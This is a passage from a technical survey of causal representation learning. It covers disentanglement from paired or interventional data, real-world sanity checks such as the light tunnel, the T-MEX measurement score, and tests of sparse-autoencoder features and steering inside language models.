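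The pairs rule out these mixed latents. G_2 is the same in both images of a pair, so one latent of a correct encoder always stays the same, whereas both mixed latents change. Researchers can therefore choose an encoder by checking that one of its latents stays the same within each pair, without recording which factor changed.

### Isolating factors by intersection

It is enough if several factors change at once, as long as they change in different combinations. Suppose printed objects vary continuously in colour, size and angle, and someone collects three kinds of pairs:

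- **A:** colour and size change
- **B:** size and angle change
- **C:** colour and angle change

If a smooth encoder with three latents loses no information, and keeps Z_3 unchanged in A pairs and Z_1 unchanged in B pairs, then Z_3 depends only on the angle and Z_1 only on the colour. Changing Z_2 alone and decoding the result can't change the colour or angle, so it changes only the size, the one factor that changes in both A and B pairs.

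These two kinds of pairs are not enough, because Z_2 could equal size + colour + angle. Changing Z_2 alone would still change only the size, but repainting an object would also change Z_2. The C pairs rule out this encoding if the encoder must also keep Z_2 unchanged when size stays fixed. With all three kinds of pairs, any two kinds share exactly one changed factor, and each latent matches one factor.

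Shu and colleagues prove in general that if changing one set of latents affects only the matching factors, and the same is true of a second set, then changing the latents shared by both sets affects only the factors shared by both. They tested six such intersections on Shapes3D, and five came out as predicted. They traced the exception to one training setting that kept the model from matching the data.

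### Correlated factors in pairs

Shu and colleagues' guarantee for matched pairs holds even when the factors are correlated. If a generator reproduces the distribution of pairs that share a known factor, its latent for that factor is consistent. With such pairs for every factor, the generator disentangles them all.

The intersection rule requires, instead of positivity, that any possible combination of factor values can be turned into any other by changing only some of the factors at a time, with every intermediate combination also possible. The two-printer workshop meets this condition, since a red sphere can become a red cube and then a blue cube. Reddy and colleagues' 432 images, in which shape and colour determined each other, don't meet it, because changing the shape alone always gives an impossible object. Even in the workshop, the guarantee doesn't cover blue spheres.

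*Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Locatello, Poole and colleagues, 2020) removed the need to know which factor each pair shares. Its theorem requires knowing only how many factors change, and that number must be the same in every pair. For every factor, there must also be some chance that it is the only one left unchanged in both of two randomly chosen pairs. Any model that satisfies these constraints and matches the distribution of pairs recovers the factors up to permutation and elementwise transformation. The theorem assumes independent factors, although Träuble and colleagues later found that training on pairs also worked well with correlated ones.

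In practice, the number of changes may vary and be unknown. Ada-GVAE, which Träuble and colleagues also used, measures how much the encoder's distributions for each latent differ between the two images. It treats a latent as unchanged if its difference is less than the midpoint between the largest and smallest differences. With differences of 0, 0.1 and 6, the midpoint is 3, so the first two latents count as unchanged. This rule finds the right number of changes for a disentangled encoder only if the changes are of similar size, although Locatello and colleagues remark that it always does. If a perfect encoder gave differences of 0, 2 and 6, two factors would have changed, but the rule would find only one.

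The researchers trained 6,000 models on pairs from five image datasets and compared them with 9,000 models trained on single images. The models trained on pairs were consistently more disentangled, even when the number of changed factors varied randomly from pair to pair, and they did best when few factors changed. The researchers could also choose among these models by reconstruction error, without any labels. Here too, the experimenters controlled every factor, so the study left open where to find such pairs.

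### When one factor causes another

Looking for unchanged latents can give the wrong answer if factors affect each other. In the dimmer example, brightness b equals the dimmer's setting s plus daylight. The table shows one scene, with daylight of 0.5, under two alternative interventions.

| | s | b | b − s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| After setting the dimmer to 2 | 2 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
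| After setting the brightness to 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

Turning the dimmer changes both true factors. But if the latents are s and b − s, each intervention changes exactly one. A method that minimizes the number of changes would therefore select these latents over the true factors, even though b − s mixes two factors.

The mistake can be detected from whether the new values depend on the dimmer. After a perfect intervention on the brightness, the new value of b − s depends on the dimmer, although the new brightness does not. If someone sets the brightness to 3, b − s becomes 2 when the dimmer is at 1, but 1 when the dimmer is at 2.

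Brehmer, Lippe and colleagues (2022), in *Weakly supervised causal representation learning*, used this independence to prove that pairs with no labels for the intervention targets can identify causally related factors and their causal graph. Each intervention must be perfect, affect at most one factor directly, and set it to a random value. Every factor must be the target in some pairs. Everything the intervention doesn't affect, such as the daylight, must stay the same across each pair. With general mixing and more than two factors, one perfect intervention on each factor is enough here, whereas the theorems for unpaired data needed two.

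Like the theorems of von Kügelgen and colleagues, this one allows factors to be correlated because they affect each other, but not because of hidden confounders. The factors must also be continuous.

Brehmer and colleagues compared their model with one that used the same pairs but assumed the factors did not affect each other. They tested both on a two-factor toy problem, rendered objects under a coloured spotlight, and CausalCircuit, a simulation of a robot arm pressing lights that can switch one another on.

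| Data | Model | DCI disentanglement | Intervention targets identified | Errors in the causal graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy problem | Causal | 0.99 | 96% | 0 |
| Toy problem | No effects between factors | 0.35 | 96% | 1 |
| Objects | Causal | 0.99 | 98% | 0 |
| Objects | No effects between factors | 0.82 | 98% | 1.67 |
| CausalCircuit | Causal | 0.97 | 100% | 0 |
| CausalCircuit | No effects between factors | 0.34 | 100% | 5 |

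The simpler model identified the targets just as accurately, but its latents were much more entangled. One would expect this from latents like b − s, which show when someone has intervened on the brightness but don't measure the brightness itself.

The causal model worked reliably with no more than about ten factors, and it had difficulty separating the lights when they could only be on or off.

### Minimal causal variables

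A video is a long series of before-and-after pairs, although several things may change between frames. *CITRIS* (Lippe, Magliacane and colleagues, 2022) assumes a record of which factors were intervened on at each step, such as a log of a robot's actions might provide. The record need not include the factors' new values, and the interventions can be soft.

The method also assumes that each factor depends only on the previous frame, any intervention on it, and its own independent noise. Factors can be strongly correlated because of shared causes in the past, but they can't affect each other within a frame. The dimmer, for example, would have to change the wall's brightness one frame later. Training divides the latents into groups, one for each factor, and models their distribution as

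p(z_new | z_old, targets) = product over groups i of p(group i of z_new | z_old, target i),

where target i records whether there was an intervention on factor i. An extra group, with no target, holds whatever the interventions do not affect.

This arrangement may recover only part of a factor. Suppose a ball rolls inside one of two adjacent boxes, each 10 cm wide. An intervention moves it to the other box without changing its distance from the box's left edge, so a ball at 3 cm jumps to 13 cm. Lippe and colleagues call the part that the intervention affects, here which box the ball is in, the minimal causal variable. Their theorem guarantees recovery of this part, and the rest goes into the extra group. If the intervention also changed the ball's place within the box, the minimal causal variable would be its full position.

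Lippe and colleagues also prove that if interventions always target two factors together or not at all, no method can separate them in some systems. For example, if a ball's horizontal and vertical positions follow Gaussian distributions with the same constant variance, a rotated pair of axes may describe its motion equally well.

The main CITRIS experiment used videos of 3D objects with seven factors, including position, rotation, shape and the colours of the object and the lighting. At each step, every factor had a 10% chance of an intervention. The test images had independent factors, so correlation between factors could not inflate the scores. The best version of CITRIS, which started from a pretrained autoencoder, had an R² of 0.98 between each factor and its own latents. A comparison method that received the same intervention targets but did not tie each latent to one of them scored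 0.80, and a method that assumed independent factors scored 0.61.

The score reflects both the theorem's conditions and a classifier, added during training, that predicted the intervention targets from the latents. In a simpler test with one object shape, removing this classifier lowered the R² of another version of CITRIS from 0.96 to 0.79, about the same as the 0.78 of the comparison method that received the targets.

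### Sparse mechanisms and binary interactions

Records of the targets are often unavailable. Lachapelle, Rodríguez López and colleagues (2021), in *Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity Regularization*, propose favouring latents whose mechanisms are sparse, meaning that each latent depends on few others. To see why this can help, suppose two factors change over time as follows:

- new G_1 = 0.9 G_1 + noise
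- new G_2 = 0.5 G_2 + noise

Each factor depends only on its own past, so two arrows describe the system. For the sum S = G_1 + G_2 and the difference D = G_1 − G_2, the equations become

- new S = 0.7 S + 0.2 D + noise
- new D = 0.2 S + 0.7 D + noise.

The mixed latents need four arrows, so a penalty on arrows favours the true factors. If both coefficients were 0.9, the sum and difference would also each depend only on their own past, and the penalty could not distinguish them from the true factors. If the true factors affected each other heavily, the penalty could even favour the wrong latents.

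According to Lippe and colleagues, this approach can treat interventions as external actions whose targets are unknown, but it requires one-dimensional factors and enough variation in the data. The experiments on images were still in progress when the 2021 paper appeared.

BISCUIT (Lippe et al., 2023) also works without known targets. It assumes that an agent's interaction with each factor is binary, so at each step the agent either affects the factor or doesn't. For n factors, it requires at least ⌊log₂ n⌋ + 2 different actions, where the brackets mean rounding down. Ten factors therefore need at least five actions.

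A simple count gives the same number. With five actions, each factor has one of 32 possible patterns of yes-or-no entries recording which actions affect it. Swapping every yes and no gives a pattern that switches at the same moments, so only 16 patterns are distinguishable. One of these never switches and is useless, so five actions can distinguish up to 15 factors, while four can distinguish only seven.

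Researchers are still studying interventions in images and video. *Learning Robust Intervention Representations with Delta Embeddings* (2025) is about representing the intervention itself. *Do-JEPA* (2026) adds interventions to latent world models, which predict how a scene's representation will change. *Intervene, Calibrate, Discover* (2026) is about learning causal structure from pixels.

### When do such data exist?

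Some equipment produces suitable pairs automatically. *Challenges in Disentangling Independent Factors of Variation* (2017) gives the example of a stereo camera, whose two images differ only in viewpoint if they are taken at the same moment. Isolating other factors requires other sources of pairs.

Video is easier to find, but several things can change at once. Locatello and colleagues point out that between two nearby frames of a robot arm, the arm and the objects may both move and the lighting may change. Brehmer and colleagues acknowledge that real sequences are unlikely to match their assumption that everything unaffected by the intervention stays exactly the same. In some fields, pairs are impossible to collect. Standard methods of sequencing a single cell's RNA destroy the cell, so biologists cannot measure it again after an intervention and must compare different cells.

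Locatello and colleagues also tested what happens when a supposed single-factor change affects several factors. For each pair, they gave one algorithm a label naming one factor that had changed, though others might have changed too. The labels generally helped when only the named factor had changed, but disentanglement scores fell when others had changed as well, especially on datasets with more factors. Ada-GVAE does not need these labels because it estimates which factors changed.

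Estimating the changes helps only if the factors sometimes change separately. Suppose someone repaints printed objects, and every new coat of paint changes both colour and gloss. No intersection of changed factors contains colour without gloss, so two latents that mix them may fit every pair as well as the true factors do. These latents would pass the PIDA test only if it treated colour and gloss as one group. Adding pairs in which only the colour changes could separate the two factors, but someone would have to choose new paint with the same gloss as the old.

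## Do the recovery guarantees hold on real measurements?

The recovery theorems describe what an ideal encoder would learn from unlimited data that satisfy every assumption. Checking whether a trained encoder comes close to this ideal on real data requires a physical system whose factors are known. Yao and colleagues list applications of causal representation learning in climate science, ecology, psychometrics and biomedicine. But Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025), in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, point out that the real datasets used to illustrate new methods often have no known factors to compare with the latents. They therefore took their data from a machine whose settings they controlled.

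### The light tunnel

The machine is a long chamber with a light source at one end. A computer sets five factors: the brightness of the red, green and blue LEDs, and the angles θ_1 and θ_2 of two polarising filters. A camera behind the filters photographs the light, while sensors measure its intensity at three points, the current the source draws, and the two angles.

The physics is simple. Pixel values rise roughly in proportion to the LED settings, except in the overexposed centre of the image. The filters dim the light by a factor proportional to

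cos²(θ_1 − θ_2) + a small constant.

Turning both filters by 10° therefore leaves the dimming unchanged. The individual angles show up only in a ring of reflections from the filters' frames, which makes different settings produce different images, as the theorems require. However, images taken at the same settings can still vary, because the LEDs flicker and the camera adds noise. The relative strength of this noise depends on the angles.

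The computer draws the settings from a causal model that the experimenters chose to suit each method, so the experiment tests only the assumptions about the mixing function, not those about how the factors affect each other.

Gamella and colleagues added two controls. They repeated each experiment on artificial images and sensor readings from a noise-free simulator of the tunnel. They also trained a small network on 5,000 labelled images, and it predicted the settings of new images with an R² of 0.98 on one dataset and 0.91 on another. The images therefore contain the information that the methods are supposed to recover.

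### Three methods in the tunnel

Gamella and colleagues tested one method from each of three families, favouring methods with available code. The contrastive method, by Buchholz and colleagues, compares environments. Gamella's team gave it 10,000 ordinary images and another 10,000 for each of five interventions. Each intervention shifted the mean of one setting. The team gave CITRIS a sequence of images and a record of the intervention targets, with 80,000 images for training.

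| Method and score | Simulated tunnel | Real tunnel |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive: MCC | 0.89 | 0.29 |
| Contrastive: errors in the causal graph | 2.0 | 7.6 |
| CITRIS: average R² between a factor and its own latents | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| CITRIS: highest R² between a factor and latents assigned elsewhere | 0.64 | 0.62 |

The contrastive method did fairly well on simulated images. Its two graph errors could come from a single reversed arrow, which counts as two errors. On real images it failed, and its five training runs produced very different graphs. The MCC of 0.89 is hard to interpret because correlation between factors can inflate it. The interventions, as described, were also soft, because they added to a setting without removing the influence of its causes. For soft interventions, the theory guarantees recovery only up to ancestors, so even a perfect run might not reach an MCC of 1.

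CITRIS failed on both kinds of data. The version that scored 0.98 in the original publication started from a pretrained autoencoder, whereas Gamella and colleagues used a variant that trains its encoder from scratch. The original experiments also used the true factors to choose among trained models. Gamella and colleagues did not, because a practitioner wouldn't know those factors. There was no sign in the scores computed during training that this choice made the results worse.

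The third method, which Dingling Yao and others published in 2024, looks for factors that different kinds of measurement share. The camera image depends on all five factors, but the current and the first two light sensors depend only on the three colours, so they should share only the colours with the image. Similarly, each angle sensor shares only its own filter's angle with the image.

This multiview method recovered the colours, with an R² of about 0.8 for red, 0.7 for green and 0.9 for blue in typical configurations. It did not recover the angles, for which R² was roughly 0.1 to 0.4. Results on simulated data were similar. The theory would suggest the opposite pattern, because the colour measurements violate an assumption of the theorem that the angle measurements meet. Different colours can produce similar readings from the current and light sensors, whereas the angle sensors almost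 copy the angles.

### Assumptions, data or optimisation?

A method can fail because the data violate its assumptions, there is too little data, or training misses a better solution. Gamella and colleagues searched over training settings and checked that the losses were falling. They also ran each method on synthetic data like that in its original publication to make sure their code worked. The remaining explanations differ between the methods.

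The contrastive method seems to fail because one of its assumptions is violated. Its implementation assumes that the factors determine the image exactly, and it worked much better when they did. None of 54 combinations of training settings raised its average score above 0.36. Gamella and colleagues attribute the poor results to noise, but their simulator also smooths away some of the detail in the ring that reveals the filter angles. Adding noise to the simulated images would separate the effects of these two differences. The method also has to detect interventions in its latents, and Gamella and colleagues suggest that it may lack the statistical power to do this with noisy images, in which case more images could help.

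For the multiview method, optimisation is the more likely problem. The same image encoder recovered the angles with an R² of 0.993 when trained with labels, so it was capable of the task, but without labels it missed them even in noise-free images. Gamella and colleagues guess that colours are easier to find because an image stores red, green and blue in separate channels, but they don't rule out a shortage of data. One could test for an optimisation failure by taking an encoder that recovers the angles and computing its loss under the objective used without labels. A lower loss than training reached would show that training had missed a better solution.

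The failure of CITRIS remains unexplained. Its theory allows for noisy observations, and removing the noise hardly changed its scores. It has several components that interact during training, so a fault in one could spoil the rest. Gamella and colleagues suggest trying it on a simpler version of the tunnel with only the three colours.

These results are consistent with the theorems, but they show that satisfying most of the assumptions is not enough in practice. Li and colleagues found a related problem with *CausalVerse*, a benchmark of realistic simulations. They combined causal constraints on the latent variables with different training tasks, such as reconstructing an image or predicting its hidden parts. How well a constraint worked depended strongly on the task, and they say research on causal representations has largely neglected the choice of task.

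Gamella and colleagues expect a method that fails on a system as simple as the tunnel to fail on harder ones, but a method that succeeds there might still fail elsewhere. *CIDER-FM* (2026) uses their measurements to estimate how the red LED affects a light sensor when the filter angles are hidden. It takes the LED settings as given, so it doesn't test whether a method can recover them from images.

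### Scoring factors that cause one another

The multiview latents meant to contain only the colours also predicted the second filter's angle, with an R² of about 0.6. These latents may be entangled, but the causal model used to generate the settings made the factors correlated, so even perfect colour latents could have predicted the angle to some extent. Gamella and colleagues later corrected a statement about R² in their paper after discussions with Francesco Locatello, one of the method's developers, and others.

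In the dimmer example, where the dimmer's setting and the daylight each have variance 1, a latent that copies the dimmer exactly predicts brightness with

R² = 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.5.

If the variance of the daylight were 0.01, R² would be 0.99, though the latent would be no better. Yao and colleagues conclude that R² measures how predictable a factor is, not whether a method has identified it. MCC has a similar weakness.

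Gamella and colleagues avoided the problem for CITRIS by scoring it on images with independent settings, but this is harder with ordinary photographs. *Causal Flow-based Variational Auto-Encoder for Disentangled Causal Representation Learning* (Fan, Kou and Gao, 2023) gives the example of faces, where smiling makes an open mouth more likely.

Scores such as FactorVAE's, which are based on the latent that varies least across a batch of images sharing one factor's value, also need care when one factor affects another. If we select photographs with the same brightness, the variance of the dimmer's setting falls from 1 to 0.5, because brightness is evidence about the dimmer. A latent that perfectly captures the dimmer then varies less too. If we instead set the brightness directly, the dimmer's variance stays at 1. A causal version of the score would use batches made by setting the factor, which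 requires real interventions or the true causal model.

The same requirement can arise in training. In *Weakly Supervised Disentangled Generative Causal Representation Learning*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2022) prove that models with an independent prior fail to disentangle causally related factors even when trained with labels. They replace this prior with a structural causal model. Their method needs labels for at least about 100 images, and the user must know at least the causal order of the factors in advance.

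### Latents as measurements

Yao and colleagues propose treating each latent as a measurement of one or more factors, much as a thermometer reading measures temperature. A measurement model lists which factors each latent should depend on. The list can come from a recovery theorem or from the task the latents will be used for. If a latent depends on only one factor, it measures that factor exclusively.

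Their score, Test-based Measurement Exclusivity (T-MEX), compares this list with data. For every latent Z_j and factor G_i, a statistical test checks whether

Z_j is independent of G_i, given all the other factors.

If the test rejects independence, the latent counts as depending on the factor. T-MEX is the number of latent–factor pairs whose result differs from the list, so lower is better.

Suppose the two latents should measure the dimmer's setting s and the brightness b, but the second measures b − s instead. Among photographs with the same brightness, this latent still changes with the dimmer. The test detects this dependence, which is not on the list, so T-MEX is 1. A latent that measured b would stay constant among these photographs, however strongly the dimmer affected the brightness, and T-MEX would be 0.

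Like PIDA, the comparison checks whether a latent responds to other factors when its own stays fixed. It uses ordinary observations instead of interventions, but it still needs labels for the factors and enough variation in each one when the others are fixed. Reddy and colleagues' 432 images lack that variation because shape determined colour, so the tests would find no dependence of any latent on either factor. With one latent intended for each factor, T-MEX would be 2 for every encoder, even a perfect one, because both expected dependences would be missing.

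Chance also affects the score. At the usual 5% significance level, each latent-factor pair that should be independent has up to a 5% chance of testing as dependent. A latent that should measure only one of three factors has two such pairs, so its T-MEX score should average at most 0.1 if the tests never miss a real dependence.

Yao and colleagues checked this in a simulation with three hidden factors, using 50 datasets of 4,096 samples each. The latent was supposed to measure only G_1. They compared a fully trained encoder, an encoder trained for only 51 steps, and a version of the fully trained encoder contaminated by adding 0.2 G_2 − 0.1 G_3 to its latent.

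| Encoder | T-MEX | R² for G_1 | R² for G_2 | R² for G_3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.12 | 0.998 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Barely trained | 1.18 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Contaminated | 2.00 | 0.94 | 0.54 | 0.66 |

The fully trained encoder's T-MEX is close to chance level. R² is misleading here because the contaminated latent predicts G_2 and G_3 less well than the clean one, even though only the contaminated latent contains them. The added terms may have partly cancelled the existing correlation.

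The hidden factor G_1 also confounded two observed variables, and Yao and colleagues used the latent to adjust for it when estimating the effect of one on the other. The error in the estimated effect rose with T-MEX. But T-MEX counts unwanted dependences without measuring their size. The contaminated encoder has the worst score, although its latent is much closer to G_1 than the barely trained encoder's. With enough data, the tests would detect even trivial contamination.

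### A correct graph with entangled latents

Researchers often also score the causal graph that a method finds among its latents by counting the arrows that differ from the true graph. Yao and colleagues show that a method can get a perfect graph score even when its latents are entangled. They simulated 100 systems in which factor G_1 affects factor G_2 and both affect factor G_3. The latent for G_1 was a weighted sum of G_1 and G_2, while the other two latents were each a rescaled copy of one factor. LiNGAM, a standard algorithm for linear causal models, still found the correct graph among the latents in 77 of the systems.

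The simulation is an extreme case. The causal coefficients were between 1 and 10, while the noise coefficients were between 0.005 and 0.02. A typical system might have

G_2 = 5 G_1 + 0.01 × noise.

A latent equal to 3 G_1 + 4 G_2 is then 23 G_1 + 0.04 × noise, which is almost exactly a rescaled copy of G_1. The algorithm therefore receives nearly the same data as it would from disentangled latents. An intervention on G_2 would reveal the difference, because the latent would change while G_1 stayed the same. The result supports the recommendation to report graph scores only alongside a check on the latents, but it doesn't show how often the problem would occur with more noise.

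### Grooming ants

Yao and colleagues also applied T-MEX to 44 real videos of ants in groups of three. The videos came from a randomised experiment in which biologists tested whether a treatment changed how often the ants groomed. People had labelled only some of the videos, so a classifier had to label the rest.

An accurate classifier can still lead to a wrong estimate of a treatment's effect. Suppose ants groom in 20% of frames with or without the treatment. A classifier makes no mistakes on untreated ants, but in videos of treated ants it labels 5% of the other frames as grooming. If the two groups are equally large, it is right 98% of the time. But it labels 24% of the treated frames as grooming, so the estimated effect is four percentage points when the true effect is zero. T-MEX can detect this error by testing whether the prediction depends on the treatment given the true behaviour.

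Yao and colleagues trained 2,400 classifiers on features from a pretrained image model and kept those with an accuracy above 80%. Classifiers that passed the T-MEX test had significantly smaller errors in the estimated treatment effect (p = 0.0047). That p-value probably overstates the evidence, because the classifiers learned from the same videos and are not independent. They also learned from grooming labels, so the experiment tests T-MEX as a score and provides no evidence that training without labels can recover factors from real video.

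## How are interventional definitions tested inside language models?

A language model turns text into lists of numbers, called activations, layer by layer, and predicts the next word from the last list. Sparse autoencoders and similar tools rewrite one layer's activations as features, which correspond to latents. The factors are properties of the text, such as tense or sentiment, which researchers in this field call concepts. Because the model is a program, an experimenter can set any activation to any value and run the rest of the computation.

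### Editing the text or editing the activations

To test whether a feature represents the past tense, an experimenter can rewrite a sentence from the present to the past and check that this feature changes while the others stay the same. This resembles PIDA, because in both cases the experimenter changes a factor and observes the latents. The test shows what the feature responds to, but not whether the model uses it, since a feature can track tense perfectly even if no later layer depends on it.

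In the other test, the experimenter leaves the text unchanged, raises the feature, and checks whether the model's output moves into the past tense and whether anything else about it changes. Besserve and colleagues tested image generators in a similar way. The test can show that the edit affects the output under the tested conditions, but not that the feature responds to tense in ordinary text, since a direction that the model never uses on its own may still alter the output when someone raises it.

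Both tests provide more than a correlation between a feature and a concept. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller et al., 2026) gives the example of a model that refuses harmful requests. Activations that predict refusal may share a cause with it without affecting it. If setting the activations changes how often the model refuses, they affect refusal on the tested prompts. But the model may have other refusal mechanisms, and the effect may not carry over to new attempts to trick the model.

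### Moving Paris to Asia

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is an early benchmark for editing activations. It covers five types of entity, each with four to six attributes. For example, each of the 3,552 cities has a country, language, continent, time zone, latitude and longitude.

The experimenter gives the model the prompt "Paris is in the continent of", but replaces the continent feature with the value it takes when the model reads "Tokyo is a large city". If the feature encodes the continent, the answer should change from Europe to Asia. The same edit should not change the answer to "People in Paris speak", which should still be French. The benchmark has a score for each requirement:

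- **Cause:** how often the edit changes the target attribute to its new value.
- **Iso:** how often the other attributes keep their old values.

The overall score is the average of the Cause and Iso scores. The benchmark generally uses only questions that the model answers correctly, so an edit that does nothing would score 100% on Iso and near zero on Cause, or about 50% overall. An edit that turned Paris into Tokyo in every respect would also score about 50%, with a high Cause score and a low Iso score.

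The table gives overall scores, in per cent, for the language model Llama2-7B. Each is the best result from any layer.

| Method | Supervision | New entities | New prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace all activations at the site | None | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Principal component analysis | None | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| Sparse autoencoder | None | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Adversarial probe | Attribute labels | 48.8 | 50.9 |
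| Distributed alignment search (DAS) | Correct answers after edits | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| Multi-task DAS | The same, including for other attributes | 60.1 | 65.6 |

DAS searches for directions in the space of activations that produce the new answer when the experimenter swaps them. The multi-task version is also trained to keep the other answers the same, so it optimises both halves of the score. The sparse autoencoder did slightly worse than an edit that does nothing. Huang and colleagues note that the autoencoder also reconstructs activations imperfectly, a problem the other methods do not have. These 2024 results come from a single model, so they are weak evidence about newer autoencoders.

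Some attributes were harder to separate than others. With ordinary DAS, editing the continent feature also changed the time zone 62% of the time. Multi-task training largely removed this effect, but none of the five supervised methods could separate country from language, or latitude from longitude.

This kind of failure may occur because the country feature also contains information about language, or because the model infers the language from the country. In the second case, even a perfect country feature would fail, because changing Paris's country to Japan would also change its language. Iso corresponds to the "no total effect" reading of disentanglement, which does not hold the other attribute fixed. If someone could find a separate language feature, setting it to French during the edit could help distinguish the two explanations.

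### Four concepts with a controlled correlation

RAVEL takes its attributes from the real world, where country and language are correlated to begin with. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, generated their own sentences so that they could control the correlations. A grammar produced 382,459 training sentences and 1,007 test sentences, with labels for four concepts:

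- **Voice:** active or passive
- **Tense:** present or past
- **Sentiment:** positive, neutral or negative
- **Domain:** news, science, fantasy or other

The sentence "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" is in the active voice and present tense, has positive sentiment, and is about science. The researchers correlated sentiment with topic by making positive sentences more common among those about science. They raised the correlation in steps from 0 to 0.9, then to 1.

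They trained several kinds of sparse autoencoder on the activations of two small language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. The language models did not change, so the added correlation affected only the autoencoders. They compared these autoencoders with published ones trained on natural text and with probes, which are simple classifiers trained on the concept labels.

The first scores were correlational. MCC is the average correlation between each concept and its best feature. The probes' MCC started to fall once the correlation in the training data rose above 0.5, but it was clearly the highest until that correlation reached 0.9. Sparse shift autoencoders (SSAEs), which learn from the differences between pairs of sentences, kept a steady MCC even when the correlation in the training data was 1.

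Searching thousands of features for the best match can inflate MCC. Joshi and colleagues found that random noise scored 0.83 when there were half as many latents as examples. Mueller and colleagues guarded against this by choosing features on the training sentences and measuring correlations on the test sentences, where the concepts were independent.

They also used an extended version of DCI. All the autoencoders scored high on disentanglement, which means most features helped to predict only one concept. Simple classifiers could recover every concept from the features. But completeness was low because each concept was spread over many features. Predicting a concept nearly as well as possible generally took about ten features.

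The high disentanglement scores may be partly an artefact of the number of features. In tests by Joshi and colleagues, latents that linearly mixed the factors scored about 0.42 with 1.5 times as many latents as factors, and about 0.80 with ten times as many. Sparse autoencoders usually have far more features than the four concepts in this experiment.

### Steering one feature

From these scores, Mueller and colleagues predicted that each feature would control its own concept and little else. If steering failed, they expected it to be because a feature had too little effect on its target concept, since other features encoded the rest of that concept.

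To test this, they took the feature most correlated with each concept value, such as "science", and set it to five times its highest value in the training data. Probes on the model's final layer then estimated how much the log-odds of every concept value had changed. The researchers calculated two ratios, ignoring the signs of the changes:

- **Selectivity** of a feature: its effect on its own concept value, divided by the sum of its effects on the values of other concepts.
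- **Independence** of a concept value: the effect of its own feature on it, divided by the sum of the effects of other concepts' features on it.

In a made-up example, steering the science feature raises the log-odds of "science" by 3 and of "positive" by 1. Steering the positive feature raises the log-odds of "positive" by 4 and of "science" by 2. If these were the only two values, the science feature's selectivity would be 3/1 = 3, and the independence of "science" would be 3/2 = 1.5. Neither ratio has an upper limit.

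The table shows average scores for three kinds of autoencoder. Two common designs, ReLU and Top-K, differ in how they keep most features at zero.

| Autoencoder | Correlation in training | Pythia: independence | Pythia: selectivity | Gemma: independence | Gemma: selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| ReLU | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| Top-K | 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
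| Top-K | 0.9 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| SSAE | 0.1 | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| SSAE | 0.9 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.36 |

Steering generally raised the target concept, but the prediction about other concepts was wrong. Every average selectivity was below 1, so the side effects typically added up to more than the intended effect. Individual side effects could still be fairly small, because the four concepts have eleven values, and seven to nine of these belong to concepts other than the target. If the sum includes all of these, the average side effect is roughly 40% as large as the intended effect at a selectivity of 0.3, and about 15% at 0.84. Some features did much better than average, and the most selective SSAE feature in Pythia scored 1.29.

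Raising the correlation from 0.1 to 0.9 increased six of the twelve averages and reduced the other six. The correlation in the autoencoders' training data therefore does not explain the side effects, which were already present at 0.1. But both language models were trained on ordinary text, where positive words may be more common in some domains than in others. The experiment did not control those correlations, so they could still be causing the side effects.

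### Why good scores did not give control

The correlational scores measure how features respond to text, and steering measures how the output responds to features. Take a toy model with two activations, a and b. Sentences about science raise a by 1, and positive sentences raise b by 1. Two features that copy a and b are perfectly disentangled in every test that changes the text. Now suppose that the later layers calculate how positive the output will be as

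b + 0.5a,

perhaps because the model has learned that writing about science tends to be upbeat. Raising the science feature by 1 then makes the output more positive by 0.5, although the feature contains no information about the sentiment of the input.

The autoencoder can also cause side effects itself. Its encoder reads a feature from the activations and its decoder writes the edited value back, but the direction the decoder writes may affect several concepts even if the feature tracks only one. Low completeness adds to the problem. If a concept is spread across ten features, steering one of them changes the activations differently than a real sentence would.

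Mueller and colleagues considered another possible explanation, that the best-correlated feature is the wrong one to steer. They cite Arad and colleagues (2025), who found that the features that detect a concept in the input are almost entirely different from those that control it in the output. Mueller and colleagues therefore repeated the test with features chosen for their estimated effect on the final-layer probes. The effects were much larger, but selectivity and independence were slightly lower.

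Interactions between features do not explain the side effects either. The researchers steered two features at once and compared the result with the sum of their separate effects. The two agreed almost perfectly, with an R² of at least 0.98 in every case. In the invented example, steering both features would raise "science" by 3 + 2 = 5 and "positive" by 1 + 4 = 5, but each feature would still change both concepts. Showing that two features do not interact therefore does not show that they can be controlled separately.

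This additivity is less informative for SSAEs. The researchers trained them on the final layer, the same layer that the probes read. A linear probe's response to two combined edits in that layer is the sum of its responses to each edit, so the result was nearly guaranteed. The other autoencoders edited a middle layer, so their additivity is evidence about how the rest of the model works.

The strength of the edits is a reason for caution, because five times a feature's maximum is far outside its normal range. RAVEL instead copies values that the feature takes on real text. Mueller and colleagues tried weaker edits in the additivity test, but the selectivity scores come from the strongest setting. Those scores also rely on probes rather than on text that the model wrote. In one sample of generated text, Gemma continued "Once upon a time" with a memory of buying pencils for children. When steered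 towards science, it wrote about a girl with congenital heart disease. The domain changed as intended, but most readers would say that the mood also changed.

### Can a recovery theorem guarantee control?

According to a theorem, sparse shift autoencoders (SSAEs) should avoid side effects. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* gives the example of two descriptions, "pretty pink round matte frame" and "ugly grey round metallic frame", which differ in adjective, colour and texture but share the same shape and object. An SSAE receives only the difference between the two texts' activations and is trained to reconstruct it while changing as few latents as possible.

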